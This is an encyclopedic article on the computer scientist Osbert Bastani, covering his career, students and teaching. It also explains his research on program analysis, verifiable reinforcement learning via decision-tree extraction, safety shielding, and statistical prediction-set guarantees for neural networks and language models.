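# Osbert Bastani: career and research in programming languages and trustworthy machine learning

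## Career, collaborators and research group

Osbert Bastani is a computer scientist who works on making software reliable when parts of it learn from data. He is an associate professor in the Department of Computer and Information Science at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), where he leads the Trustworthy Machine Learning Group. He trained in program analysis, the automatic checking of software to find bugs or prove that it has a given property. Much of his later work is about how much assurance such checks can still provide when a program contains a neural network, and some of it is about the people and institutions that use such systems.

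### From algebra to machine learning

Bastani published on algebra, cryptography and machine learning before his first program-analysis papers appeared in 2015. The computer science bibliography *Osbert Bastani* begins with a 2011 paper on counting the real roots of polynomials with four terms. A 2012 paper gives an encryption protocol for computing on the encrypted data of several users. In 2013 he coauthored a paper on zero-shot learning, which here means recognising a kind of object without labelled pictures of it in training. The bibliography lists at least 150 papers up to 2025, though some works appear twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper.

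By then he was at Stanford, where he spent five years on a PhD under Alex Aiken. His dissertation, *Beyond Deductive Inference in Program Analysis*, is dated November 2017 and signed by Aiken, John Mitchell and Percy Liang. A tool that checks whether an Android app leaks the user's location has to follow the data through library code, some of which is too hard for the tool to analyse. Somebody therefore has to supply a specification, a precise statement of what a piece of code does or must do (for example, that whatever goes into a list can later come out of it). Writing specifications by hand takes a lot of work, so Bastani developed algorithms that infer them.

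Bastani then spent a year at MIT as a postdoc with Armando Solar-Lezama, according to his web page, *Osbert Bastani*. There he moved towards reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Training produces a policy, the rule the system uses to choose an action in each situation. In 2018, Bastani, Yewen Pu and Solar-Lezama published a method for extracting policies simple enough to verify.

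Penn hired him that year as a research assistant professor. He became an assistant professor in fall 2022, based on a University of Pennsylvania profile, which says he was then teaching applied machine learning with the department chair, Zachary Ives, and the university's page for the course, *CIS 4190/5190* (2022), which gives the year. In 2023 he received a CAREER Award, the US National Science Foundation's grant for early-career faculty, according to Penn's faculty pages. He was promoted to associate professor after 8 April 2024, when Holly Wojcik (2024), in *Yecheng (Jason) Ma Named Apple Scholar in AIML*, still gave his title as assistant professor.

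### Proofs, statistical guarantees and field experiments

A neurosymbolic program combines ordinary code with learned components such as neural networks. For instance, a robot may use a network to find obstacles in a camera image and conventional planning code to steer around them. In the Penn profile, Bastani asked how anyone could hope to verify that such a network, guiding a car, detects every obstacle. He concedes in his *Research Statement* that nobody can guarantee this. The guarantees that are still possible depend on the part of the system and on what one is willing to assume.

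A proof covers every case that the mathematical description of a system allows. If the description of a car and its road is right, a controller proven safe keeps the car in its lane even in situations nobody tested. The weak point is the description, since a proof that assumes dry roads does not cover icy ones.

A statistical guarantee bounds the rate of errors but does not rule out an error in any individual case. Researchers run an obstacle detector on pictures with known answers, count the errors, and conclude with high confidence that it will miss, say, at most one obstacle in a hundred, though they cannot tell which one. The conclusion holds only while the detector is used on pictures similar to the ones in the test.

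Neither method can predict what people will do with a system's output. To find out, a researcher needs to run a field experiment, giving a tool to some students or clinics, withholding it from comparable ones, and comparing the outcomes. The result is an average effect for those people in that setting, and researchers need further evidence to know whether it would be the same in another school or country. Bastani has worked with all of these methods, which is unusual.

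### What his collaborators brought

In his dissertation's acknowledgments, Bastani credited Aiken with teaching him program analysis and pushing him towards problems "where the path forward is not always in sight". Saswat Anand guided him through the early years of the doctorate, and Bastani was still surprised that some of Anand's insights were not better known. He wrote that Liang taught him "everything I know about machine learning theory". The statistical guarantees that his group later developed are based on learning theory, the mathematics of how far performance on a sample predicts performance on new data.

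Isil Dillig advised Bastani on applying for academic jobs and later became his coauthor on program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from examples or a specification. A synthesizer has to search an enormous number of candidate programs. A learned model can predict which candidates are promising, and a logical solver can prove that whole families of them cannot work. In 2020 Bastani, Dillig and three colleagues combined the two. Whenever the solver ruled out programs, they used its reasoning to update the learned model, making it less likely to propose similar failures. By Bastani's account, this made synthesis 8.71 times as fast as earlier work.

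At Penn, Bastani began working with Rajeev Alur, whose listed research areas include formal methods, logic and safe autonomy. In 2019 they and Kishor Jothimurugan published a specification language for reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system has to discover from a reward alone that, for example, it must find a key before it can open a door. In their language, the user specifies the order of the subtasks, and the algorithm trains a policy for each. Later versions alternate between planning over the subtasks and learning how to perform them. Bastani reports significantly better performance than end-to-end learning on long grasping and navigation tasks. The comparison is not quite equal, because the user supplies knowledge that the end-to-end learner has to discover.

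Bastani's work on uncertainty grew out of a collaboration with Insup Lee. In 2020, Sangdon Park, Bastani, Nikolai Matni and Lee published a method for making a deep network return a set of possible answers with a guarantee. Edgar Dobriban joined them in 2022 to work on a harder case, where the system is used on data that differ from its calibration data.

Bastani has published with the roboticist Dinesh Jayaraman since 2021, and Jayaraman's CV lists a joint paper as recent as 2026. Much of this work concerns offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of recordings instead of by trial and error in the world, which could be dangerous. However, a new policy leads the robot into situations that the recordings do not contain. One remedy is to penalise policies that stray too far from the recorded situations. The researchers have applied such techniques to large collections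 of videos of people, and the resulting models let robots fold cloth or grasp complicated objects after only a few demonstrations.

Bastani continues to research programming languages, his original field, with Steve Zdancewic, whose areas the University of Pennsylvania lists as programming languages and security. The two work on program synthesis and on a programming language for combining calls to large language models.

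His wife, Hamsa Bastani, brought operations research, the study of how organisations allocate resources and make decisions, to their joint work. She coauthored his studies of students in Turkey and of medicine supplies in Sierra Leone. They have also written for a wider readership with S. Poulidis. Their article in INSEAD Knowledge's *Osbert Bastani* argues that on-demand AI assistance can erode practice and long-term skill, even among learners who know that it harms them. Another INSEAD Knowledge article, also coauthored by H. Ge, covers the surprising drawbacks of accurate AI advice.

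### The Penn group and its three directions

trustML@Penn, the group's own site, describes an exchange between two fields. Techniques from programming languages can make machine learning systems more trustworthy, and machine learning can make programmers more productive. The group divides its research into three directions.

"Trustworthy neurosymbolic systems" starts from the premise that learned components will make mistakes. The group measures how uncertain each component is, derives a probabilistic guarantee for it, and combines these into a guarantee for the whole program. The simplest way to combine them is to add their error bounds. If a detector and a tracker each err in at most 1% of cases, then at least one of them errs in at most 2%, whether or not their mistakes are related. The bound loosens with each added component.

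"Synthesizing neurosymbolic programs" deals with how to write such software. A traditional program either meets its specification or does not, but a program that looks for busy pedestrian crossings in traffic video will always make some errors, so its author can only aim for a high score on a measure such as accuracy. Stephen Mell, Zdancewic and Bastani built a search procedure for this in 2024. For each branch of the space of possible programs, it computes an upper limit on the score a program there could reach, and it discards the branch if a program it has already found scores higher than that limit. The procedure provably finds the program in its language that scores highest on the user's examples, though another program might score higher on new data. Bastani says it outperforms approaches based on general-purpose logical solvers by two orders of magnitude.

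The third direction, "machine learning for programmer productivity", covers tools that write, speed up, verify and test code. Because a learned component produces the software, the group again has to ask whether the result can be trusted. In one project, Alexander Shypula and colleagues wanted a language model to rewrite slow programs as fast ones. Training it on pairs of slow and fast versions worked poorly because the model could not distinguish large improvements from trivial ones. They therefore included the size of the speedup in the training input and asked for the largest possible speedup when they used the model. With CodeLlama-13B, the average speedup was 5.65 times, compared with 2.71 for the baseline.

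Bastani also belongs to several wider groups at Penn. ASSET, whose founding director is Alur, is a centre for safe, explainable and trustworthy AI. PRECISE works on embedded systems, PRiML works on machine learning, and PLClub is the programming languages club.

### Students

In a *Teaching Statement* from before the fall of 2024, Bastani says he had advised or was advising nine PhD students, seven master's students and eight undergraduates at Penn. Two of the PhD students had graduated, and one of them was about to start a postdoc at Microsoft Research. The other, Sangdon Park, finished in 2021 with Lee and Bastani as advisers and a thesis on "Uncertainty Estimation Toward Safe AI". Park is now an assistant professor at POSTECH in South Korea and a member of Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

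Yecheng Jason Ma, whom Bastani advised with Jayaraman, completed his PhD in 2025. He worked on foundation models for robotics, which are large models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. In one project, Ma and his coauthors had a language model write reward functions, the code that scores a robot's behaviour during training. The model writes a function in Python, a simulator tests it, and the results go back to the model for another attempt. These functions outperformed human-written ones on a benchmark of dexterous manipulation. A follow-up used the method to train a real four-legged robot to walk. This result is more telling because behaviour that works in a simulator often fails on hardware. GRASP Laboratory's *Yecheng (Jason) Ma* lists him as co-founder and chief scientist of Dyna Robotics.

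Shuo Li also finished in 2025, with Lee as co-adviser. The GRASP Laboratory lists him as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. His papers with Bastani are on safe reinforcement learning and on guarantees for language models that answer questions from retrieved documents.

Bastani and Zdancewic supervise Mell's doctorate, which is still in progress according to Zdancewic's CV. Mell describes a language for scripts that call large language models. Such scripts spend much of their time waiting for one answer before requesting the next. In his language, computations cannot have hidden effects on one another, so independent calls can run at the same time without extra work from the programmer. Bastani reports that the new version of one prompting method, which explores several lines of reasoning, ran 4.8 times as fast as the original.

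Shypula, who names Bastani as his adviser, works on AI for program optimization. Ramya Ramalingam names Aaron Roth and Bastani as her advisers and lists her subjects as uncertainty quantification, algorithmic game theory, and correctness and fairness in systems with learned parts. Bastani and Alur co-advise Emma Shedden. A University of Pennsylvania list from before Bastani's promotion also includes his advisees Sagnik Anupam and Jie Min (co-advised with Mayur Naik), Michael Yao (with James Gee) and Yimeng Zeng (with Jake Gardner).

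Some of the junior coauthors closest to Bastani's work are not listed among his advisees. They include Jothimurugan, first author of several of the papers on specifications for reinforcement learning, and Suguman Bansal, who came to Penn as a postdoc mentored by Alur and is now an assistant professor, according to Georgia Tech's *Suguman Bansal*.

The range of subjects is deliberate. Bastani writes that he usually starts doctoral students on concrete problems and then encourages them to follow their own interests, because he thinks researchers need to develop their own taste in problems that still excites other people. One student worked on generating music and poetry.

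### Teaching

Bastani regularly teaches Applied Machine Learning, a Penn course for advanced undergraduates and graduate students. He taught it with Ives in 2022, alone in fall 2023, and with Mingmin Zhao in spring 2025, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *CIS 4190/5190* (2025). He found that the material can feel like a hodgepodge because its algorithms come from statistics, neuroscience, optimization and elsewhere. He reorganised the lectures around the decisions that every learning algorithm involves: which family of models to consider, how to score their errors, and how to search for the best one. He points out where an algorithm does not fit this scheme for historical reasons.

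He and Alur also designed a seminar on trustworthy machine learning, covering robustness, uncertainty, fairness and interpretability. The seminar applies abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, to robustness, uncertainty and fairness. The technique computes with ranges of possible values instead of single values, so one calculation covers many inputs. At the time of the statement, he and Alur planned to offer the course regularly in Penn's new undergraduate degree in artificial intelligence.

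## Proofs about programs and learned policies

Android apps often call library code that a program analysis cannot process. Java's function for copying arrays runs native machine code, and Google's map library comes without its source. Bastani's dissertation describes two easy but flawed ways to handle such calls. Treating the missing code as if it does nothing causes an analysis to overlook real leaks, while allowing for any possible behaviour produces too many false alarms. The alternative is to write specifications by hand, but the Android framework has more than 5,000 classes. Bastani and his colleagues spent a year analysing suspected malware, wrote specifications for fewer than 180 of those classes, and were still finding that important ones were missing.

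### Asking an analyst

Suppose an app reads the phone's latitude, puts it in a list, takes it out again, turns it into text and sends the text as an SMS. The analysis can follow the latitude into the list, but without a specification for the list, it cannot determine that the object taken out may be the one put in, so it reports no leak. An analyst would have trouble noticing this mistake because a missed leak, unlike a false alarm, leaves no suspicious path to inspect.

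In the app's own code, however, the latitude goes into a list and something from that list goes into a text message, so a single assumption about the list would complete the leak. Bastani's algorithm looks for such gaps by provisionally assuming that every function without a specification can pass data between any of its inputs and outputs. Among the leaks that then become possible, it picks the one that relies on the fewest assumptions and shows those assumptions to an analyst, who checks the functions' documentation and supplies the correct specifications. It repeats this until it finds a leak that needs no assumptions and is therefore real, or until no leak is possible even under worst-case assumptions about the remaining functions. Bastani proves that this gives the same answer as having a specification for every function, as long as the missing functions do not pass data to each other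 through global variables.

For an app with about 497,000 lines of code, the analyst had to check 43 proposals instead of 6,478. Across 179 apps, the tool proposed 1,122 specifications of how information flows through a function, and 43% of them were correct, compared with 14% of a random sample. It also proposed 63 specifications of the kind needed for the list, which describe when two names can refer to the same object, and 35 of those were correct. The tool is useful even though about half its proposals are wrong, because checking each one takes less than a minute.

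Bastani inferred the two kinds of specification separately because inferring them together was too resource-intensive. A leak that depends on a missing specification of each kind could therefore still go undetected.

For some libraries, a tool can replace the analyst because it can run the code even if it cannot read it. Bastani's tool Atlas writes small tests, such as one that puts an object in a box, takes it out and checks that it is the same object. A passing test proves that the library can behave this way, and Atlas then generalises from the confirmed examples. It inferred correct specifications for 97% of the functions in Java's collections library, ten times as many as Bastani had written by hand. But tests cannot prove that a behaviour never happens, and in 46 apps the inferred specifications recovered only 76% of the relevant relations between names and objects.

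### Letting the developer answer

False alarms often come from code that never runs. An app may include a large third-party library and use only part of it. If an unused part would send the location to a server, the analysis may report a leak that cannot happen. The developer is most likely to know which parts run, but may also have planted the malware. Bastani therefore designed a procedure that lets an app store use the developer's answers without trusting them.

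The tool searches for the smallest set of statements whose removal would let it prove that the app has no leak. It then presents the developer with the assumption that these statements never run. A developer who disagrees has to supply a test that runs one of them, so developers can't simply reject every proposal. The tool then treats the code the test ran as reachable and searches again.

If the developer accepts, the tool inserts a command that shuts the app down just before any of those statements would run. A malware author who accepts dishonestly ends up with an app that quits when it tries to steal something, so the proof holds even if the developer lies. An honest developer can also accept by mistake, and the app might then quit on ordinary users. To make this less likely, the tool computes two sets with no statement in common and shuts the app down only if the app reaches statements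 from both.

Bastani tried this on 77 Android apps, most of them malware. Twelve of the apps had false alarms. The procedure cleared seven of these in the first round of questions and four more in the second. The false alarm in the remaining app, a browser, probably came from the way the analysis merges different calls to the same function, so no assumption about unreachable code could remove it.

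No developers took part in the experiment. The researchers played their role by reading the compiled code. They could run tests on only about half of the 12 apps because the others crashed in the emulator. Ten apps took them a few minutes each and the other two took up to two hours, mainly because the code was deliberately obfuscated. The experiment is good evidence that short lists of assumptions exist, since none had more than nine statements. It doesn't show whether real developers would answer correctly, though Bastani reasonably expects them to do better than outsiders without the source code.

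The guarantee also has a gap, because the analysis only tracks data that the program copies. An app could instead test whether the first digit of the latitude is 5, write a new 5 if so, and do the same for every other digit. The analysis would miss this leak because the app never copied the latitude. Bastani says the method could be extended to cover such cases, but that it would then raise more false alarms.

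### Learning a program's input format

The dissertation also covers specifications of what a program accepts as input. These help with fuzzing, which tests a program on many generated inputs, because a random string rarely gets past the first checks of, say, an XML parser. Bastani's tool GLADE starts from a few valid inputs. It guesses a generalisation, for example that the text between two tags can repeat, and drops the guess if the program rejects inputs built that way. Bastani, Sharma and colleagues reported in *Synthesizing Program Input Grammars* (2016) that GLADE learned four input formats almost perfectly from 50 examples each. Its test inputs reached up to six times as many new lines of code as those of two other fuzzers.

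The claim about learning formats has not held up well. For *Synthesizing Input Grammars* (2022), Bendrissou, Gopinath and Zeller spent about six person-months rebuilding GLADE from its published description and got much lower accuracy. They call the original scores "overly optimistic" and add that some were based on the wrong language. The grammars they obtained were enormous and mostly listed inputs instead of capturing their structure. They accept that such a grammar can still be good enough for fuzzing, so the replication casts less doubt on the coverage results. The problem remains open, and Bettscheider and Zeller still found room for improvement in the field in *How Good are Input Grammar Miners?* (2026).

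### From programs to neural networks

During this work, Bastani started asking similar questions about neural networks. A tiny change to a picture can often make a network mislabel it. The usual remedy is to run an algorithm that finds such altered pictures, add them to the training data and train the network again. Bastani and five coauthors looked for a way to tell whether this works. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) defines robustness at a given picture, roughly as how far one can change the picture in any direction before the label changes, and proposes two statistics based on it. The researchers found a "surprising lack of robustness" in a 23-layer network for classifying small photographs. They also found that retrained networks can overfit to the altered pictures used in retraining. Good results on the kind of attack used in retraining are therefore weak evidence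 that a network will withstand a different kind.

Another approach is to replace the network with something easier to understand. In 2017, Bastani, Carolyn Kim and Hamsa Bastani worked on explaining opaque predictive models by extracting decision trees from them. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in an answer, and a person can read it if it is small enough. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) used extraction to prove properties of policies, which are harder to analyse because each action changes the situation in which the next is taken.

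### How VIPER works

Decision trees are easy to verify, but they are hard to train by trial and error. On cart-pole, a standard problem in which a cart has to balance a pole by moving sideways, an existing method for training trees had earned only 104 of 200 possible points after 200,000 attempts. Neural networks learn such tasks easily. VIPER, the algorithm in the 2018 paper, therefore uses a trained network as a teacher and has a tree imitate it:

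1. Let the teacher play, and record every state it meets and the action it takes there.
2. Draw a training set from the records, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly.
3. Fit a decision tree to the training set.
4. Let the tree play, add the states it meets to the records along with what the teacher would have done in them, and go back to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree. The tree itself has to play during training because its small errors lead to states that the teacher would never have reached, and it must be trained on how to act in them.

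Most of this comes from an earlier imitation algorithm, DAGGER, which treats all mistakes alike. VIPER's main addition is the weighting. Let V(s) be the total reward that the teacher can expect from state s onwards if it follows its own policy. Let Q(s, a) be the total if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy after that. The weight of state s is

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is the reward that the worst available action would throw away. Imagine a cart that could still earn 100 points. If the pole is nearly upright, the teacher can correct a push in the wrong direction, so the push costs perhaps one point. If the pole is about to fall, the same push costs all 100. VIPER would then draw the dangerous state 100 times as often as the harmless one.

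Bastani and colleagues use an artificial example to show that counting mistakes without the weights can favor a student that earns nothing over one that earns almost as much as the teacher. In a long corridor, the teacher walks left and takes an exit just before the end, where it collects the full reward. A student that always walks left disagrees with the teacher only at the exit, which it misses, so it earns nothing. A student that always walks right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but reaches a slightly smaller reward at the other end.

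They also prove that, over T steps, a student falls short of the teacher by at most about T times the weighted training error. DAGGER's bound multiplies its own error by T and by the largest shortfall a single mistake can cause, which can itself be as large as T. The new bound is better only if the student is accurate in the critical states, because the weighted error already includes the shortfall each mistake causes. The bound also relies on a mathematical property that decision trees lack, so for trees the theory motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works. The evidence that VIPER works for them comes from experiments.

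### Pong and cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the Atari game Pong, on a simplified version of it, and on two versions of cart-pole.

| Task | Size of tree | Average reward | What the check established | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | 21 of 21 | How far each of five game states can change before the action might change | Under 3 seconds per state |
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes | Perfect (250 points) | After a repair, the tree never loses | Under 5 seconds |
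| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes | 200 of 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten time steps | 1.5 seconds |
| Cart-pole, stability | 3 nodes | 200 of 200 | The system returns to its target from nearby states | 3.9 seconds |

The Atari result is the weakest as a safety guarantee. The researchers had no equations for how the game behaves, so they could not prove that the tree wins, only that small changes to five particular states would not alter its action. The result does show that trees are much faster to check than neural networks. On a network trained for the same game, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The weighting also allowed a smaller tree. Without it, DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to play as well.

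In toy Pong, a wall replaces the opponent and the player loses only by missing the ball. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, so they could use a solver to look for a game that the tree loses. A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. They only needed to check 40 steps of play, because if a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, the same argument applies again from that point.

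The solver found a losing game in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and misses it. The neural teacher does not make this mistake. The researchers used the losing game to locate a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and they added one decision at the top of the tree to override it. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. With either change, the solver proved that no losing game exists. This is the most convincing result in the paper, because the tree had played perfectly in testing and the proof attempt still uncovered a real error.

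The cart-pole proofs involve more approximation. The proof for the moving cart assumes that the pole starts almost upright, covers only ten time steps and uses a linear simplification of the physics. Neither the original network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, since a policy can earn the maximum reward by keeping the pole up without bringing it to rest. To get a stable tree, the researchers had to use a conventional controller as the teacher instead, one that already has stability guarantees near the target. The resulting tree is provably stable, as the paper claims, but it does not show that VIPER can extract such a tree from a neural network.

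### What the proofs cover

These proofs apply to trees, not neural networks. That is enough if an engineer replaces the network with the tree, which performed just as well on these tasks. The replacement is less attractive on harder tasks. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, VIPER's tree needed 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network, and the paper reports no proof about that tree.

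The proofs also do not cover the physical world. Toy Pong has no friction, and its ball bounces perfectly. The trees receive positions and speeds as numbers, but a real robot would have to estimate these from camera images, probably with another neural network. Bastani and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume such inputs in safety-critical systems, and they point out that engineers have equations of motion for most real robots. This reply answers the objection about physics better than the one about cameras, because a car with a correct model of its own motion can still hit a pedestrian it fails to detect.

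In his research statement, Bastani calls the toy Pong proof, to the best of his knowledge, the first formally verified closed-loop guarantee for a learned policy. A closed-loop guarantee covers the policy and its environment as they affect each other over time. Whether this one was the first depends on what counts as such a guarantee, because the VIPER paper cites 2017 work on reinforcement learning with stability guarantees. The toy Pong result is stronger in one respect, because it shows that the policy never fails at its task, not only that it settles near a target.

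Bastani's 2021 work on driving controllers addresses a further objection, that the method will not scale. A proof about one game is manageable, but a car has to cope with an endless variety of roads, and nobody can verify them one by one. The work divides the road into segments and trains a separate neural policy for each type, such as a straight or a turn. It then proves that each policy gets the car through its own segment and, roughly, leaves it in a condition from which the next policy can safely take over. If this holds for each pair of segment types that can meet, it holds along a road of any length, so a limited number of proofs covers every road that can be built from these segments.

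This goes further than VIPER because the proofs are about the neural policies themselves. It only partly answers the objection, however, because the argument relies on roads dividing into a few repeating shapes. Bastani describes a guarantee about the geometry of the road, and the behavior of other drivers doesn't divide into a few standard pieces.

Verified reinforcement learning has not yet overcome these limits. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) write that safety concerns still restrict the use of deep reinforcement learning in safety-critical systems. They also use decision trees, but to explain the decisions of a shield. The neural policy still chooses actions, and the shield blocks any that are too risky. In their example, a vehicle is four metres from an obstacle, and an operator asks why it may not keep its speed. One tree classifies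 the situation as critical because the distance is between three and ten metres. Another shows that only braking is safe at less than five metres.

This avoids having to fit an entire policy into a tree. Rieder and colleagues report explanations several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield, which is usually a huge table. They describe their framework as the first to combine explainability with formal safety guarantees in reinforcement learning. That seems too strong, since the toy Pong tree came with a proof in 2018 and was simple enough to repair by hand. Like that proof, their method needs a model of the environment supplied in advance.

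## Statistical guarantees for machine learning systems

When nobody can verify a detector, Bastani's approach is to design the rest of the system to allow for its mistakes. He argues in his research statement that a robot can act more cautiously when its network is uncertain whether there is an obstacle ahead. To do this, the robot needs a reliable measure of the network's uncertainty, preferably one that ordinary software can use. Most planning software can't handle a 70% chance that a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, but it can take a set of places where the pedestrian might be and avoid all of them. Bastani therefore prefers prediction sets, which give several possible answers instead of one and grow when the model is less certain.

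His public comments on AI safety mostly concern engineering problems like this one. He doesn't discuss regulation or catastrophic risk in his research statement or in the University of Pennsylvania profile that includes his question about self-driving cars. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which he coauthored, comes closer to policy. It calls trustworthy algorithms a paramount need because of the risk of spreading misleading information, and cites the White House and the European Commission's announcement of the AI Act.

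### How to build a prediction set

A network that classifies pictures gives each possible label a score. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that returns the set of labels scoring at least a threshold τ. Raising τ makes the sets smaller but more likely to miss the right label.

The researchers choose τ using n calibration examples, which are pictures with known labels that were not used in training. An example counts as an error if its correct label scores below τ. They pick the largest τ that gives at most k errors. If they can tolerate an error rate of ε, k has to be smaller than εn, because the calibration examples might happen to be easy ones.

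Suppose the chosen threshold is bad, meaning that its true error rate is above ε. Raising a threshold can only add errors, so the bad threshold must be higher than the one whose true error rate is exactly ε. Call that one τ*. Since τ* is lower, it also made at most k errors on the calibration examples. But each example is an error at τ* with probability ε, so the chance of this happening is

P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ k) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

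The chance of choosing a bad threshold is therefore at most this probability. The researchers choose the largest k for which that probability is at most δ, the risk they accept of drawing an unlucky calibration set. This gives a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee that, with confidence at least 1 − δ, the prediction sets miss the right label at a rate of at most ε.

For example, let ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With 100 examples, the chance of at most four errors is 2.4% and the chance of at most five is 5.8%, so k is 4. With 28 examples, even a perfect score is not enough, because the chance of no errors is 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%. With 29 it falls to 4.7%, so at least 29 examples are needed.

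The guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. If one picture in ten comes from a night drive, the sets could miss the right label in every night picture and still meet a 10% error rate.

Park and colleagues say their bound can be shown, with some work, to be equivalent to one that Vladimir Vovk published in 2013. They added an efficient algorithm and a way to first correct the overconfident scores of deep networks, which made the largest sets noticeably smaller. Bastani describes the work as the first to show how to apply conformal prediction, the wider family of such methods, to deep neural networks. That claim depends on the word "deep", because the paper cites a 2008 work that had already applied conformal prediction to neural networks.

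They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with ε = 0.01, δ = 0.00001 and 20,000 calibration pictures. A standard bound from learning theory was useless at these settings because its formula requires a safety margin of about 3.5 percentage points, more than the entire error allowance. The new bound worked, and the sets were much larger for pictures the network had mislabelled, as they should be in a cautious system.

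### Model predictive shielding

A robot may rely on a learned policy that nobody has verified to avoid obstacles. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proposed letting such a policy act only while a simpler backup policy could still keep the robot safe afterwards.

Before each action, the controller simulates the learned policy's action and then simulates the backup policy from the resulting state. If the backup safely brings the robot to rest within a fixed number of steps, the controller takes the learned action. Otherwise, it takes the backup's action.

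Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its backup policy is to brake, which takes 10 metres. Under the learned policy, the car would hold its speed for another half second and travel 5 metres. If a wall is 20 metres ahead, the car would still have 15 metres in which to stop, so the controller allows this. If the wall is 12 metres ahead, the car would have only 7 metres, so the controller brakes at once and the car stops 2 metres short of the wall.

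The proof is by induction. The robot starts in a state from which the backup policy can keep it safe, and every action the controller takes leads to another such state. Unlike the proofs about VIPER's trees, this check covers only the robot's current situation, so it works in places that nobody has analysed beforehand. However, it requires a simulation at every step, and a robot with a poor backup policy will be safe but slow. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the framework.

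The original method assumes that the robot's physics are known exactly and that the robot sees every obstacle. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) relaxed the first assumption by allowing random disturbances with a known distribution, so safety holds with high probability instead of certainty. In 2021, Bastani and three colleagues combined shielding with prediction sets for policies that act directly on camera images, replacing the assumption of perfect sight with a known error rate.

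### Answering questions from retrieved documents

TRAQ applies prediction sets to a system that answers questions in two steps. One model finds relevant passages in a collection such as Wikipedia, and a language model then uses them to answer the question. The first model can miss the right passage, or the language model can answer incorrectly even when given it.

Li and colleagues build a set at each stage. They keep every passage that scores above a threshold and ask the language model for 30 answers based on each one. They group the answers that mean the same thing, score each group by its size, and keep the groups above a second threshold.

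The error bounds of the two stages add up, as they do for a detector and a tracker. If the first stage misses the right passage for at most 4% of questions and the second misses the right answer for at most 6%, at least 90% of the final sets contain a right answer. The researchers also search for the way to split the 10% between the stages that gives the smallest sets. At the higher coverage levels, this made the sets 16.2% smaller on average.

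Even so, the sets grow quickly as the target rises. The table gives the average number of different answers per set with GPT-3.5 as the language model.

| Question collection | 50% target | 90% target | 90% target with a PAC guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.0 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 2.5 | 8.9 | 16.3 |
| Natural Questions | 3.0 | 10.3 | 16.7 |
| SQuAD | 3.6 | 12.6 | 21.3 |

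When asked who played in *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland, a standard system gave three wrong names. TRAQ's set included the correct answer, James Mason, along with Lady Gaga, Sid Luft, Danny Kaye and Garland herself, so a user who didn't know the answer would still have to work out which of the five was right.

The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers kept only questions for which the right passage was among the first 20 and the language model could produce a right answer in 30 attempts. The 90% rate applies to those questions and would be lower over all questions. The researchers suggest including "I do not know" in the set when the model can't answer.

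### Programs with holes

A set of possible programs is usually far too large to list, so Khakhar, Mell and Bastani (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code*, represent it as one program with holes. It stands for every program that filling the holes can produce. In one example, a model wrote a database query about cars from the USA but left out a table the query needed. The algorithm replaced the doubtful part with `JOIN ?? ON ??`, and one way of filling those holes gives the right query.

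The algorithm removes only complete units of code, so brackets still match, and it gives priority to units where the model's uncertainty was high. It produces a series of versions with more and more code removed, then uses calibration examples to choose among them, much as Park and colleagues choose τ.

With a tolerated error rate of 15%, the method removed about 45% of the code in database queries and 55% in Python programs, counted in units of syntax. A simpler method removed about ten percentage points more in each case. The language models' first answers were right about 70% of the time for queries and 74% for Python. A user would therefore lose almost half of an average query to raise the success rate from 70% to at least 85%. Success means only that the holes left by the removed code can be filled in some way that makes the program right, so a program consisting of a single hole would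 always count as a success.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (2026), Xu, Tan and colleagues object that this method accepts only one reference program as correct, although programmers can write the same function in many ways. They also object that requiring each version to keep all the holes of the one before can rule out better choices. Both problems can make the algorithm remove more code than necessary, but neither makes the guarantee false. Their method generates additional programs, counts those that pass tests as correct, and drops the requirement to keep earlier holes. It removes up to 24.5% less code at the same level of risk, though its guarantee depends on the quality of the tests.

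### When the data change

The most serious objection to all these guarantees is that they assume the calibration data resemble the data in use. Bastani gives the example of a model moved to a new hospital with different patients, a change statisticians call distribution shift. Sets that missed the right diagnosis 10% of the time at the old hospital might miss it far more often at the new one, and a doctor could not tell from the sets.

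His group first tries to detect whether the data have changed. They train another network to distinguish the calibration inputs from the new ones, which doesn't require labels for the new data. If the network can reliably tell them apart, the data have changed, but Bastani acknowledges that the network may miss a change.

The same network can help correct for the change. Suppose it is given equal numbers of patients from both hospitals and estimates an 80% chance that a certain kind of patient comes from the new one. Such patients are then four times as common there as at the old hospital (0.8 / 0.2), so each one in the old data should count four times as much when the researchers choose τ.

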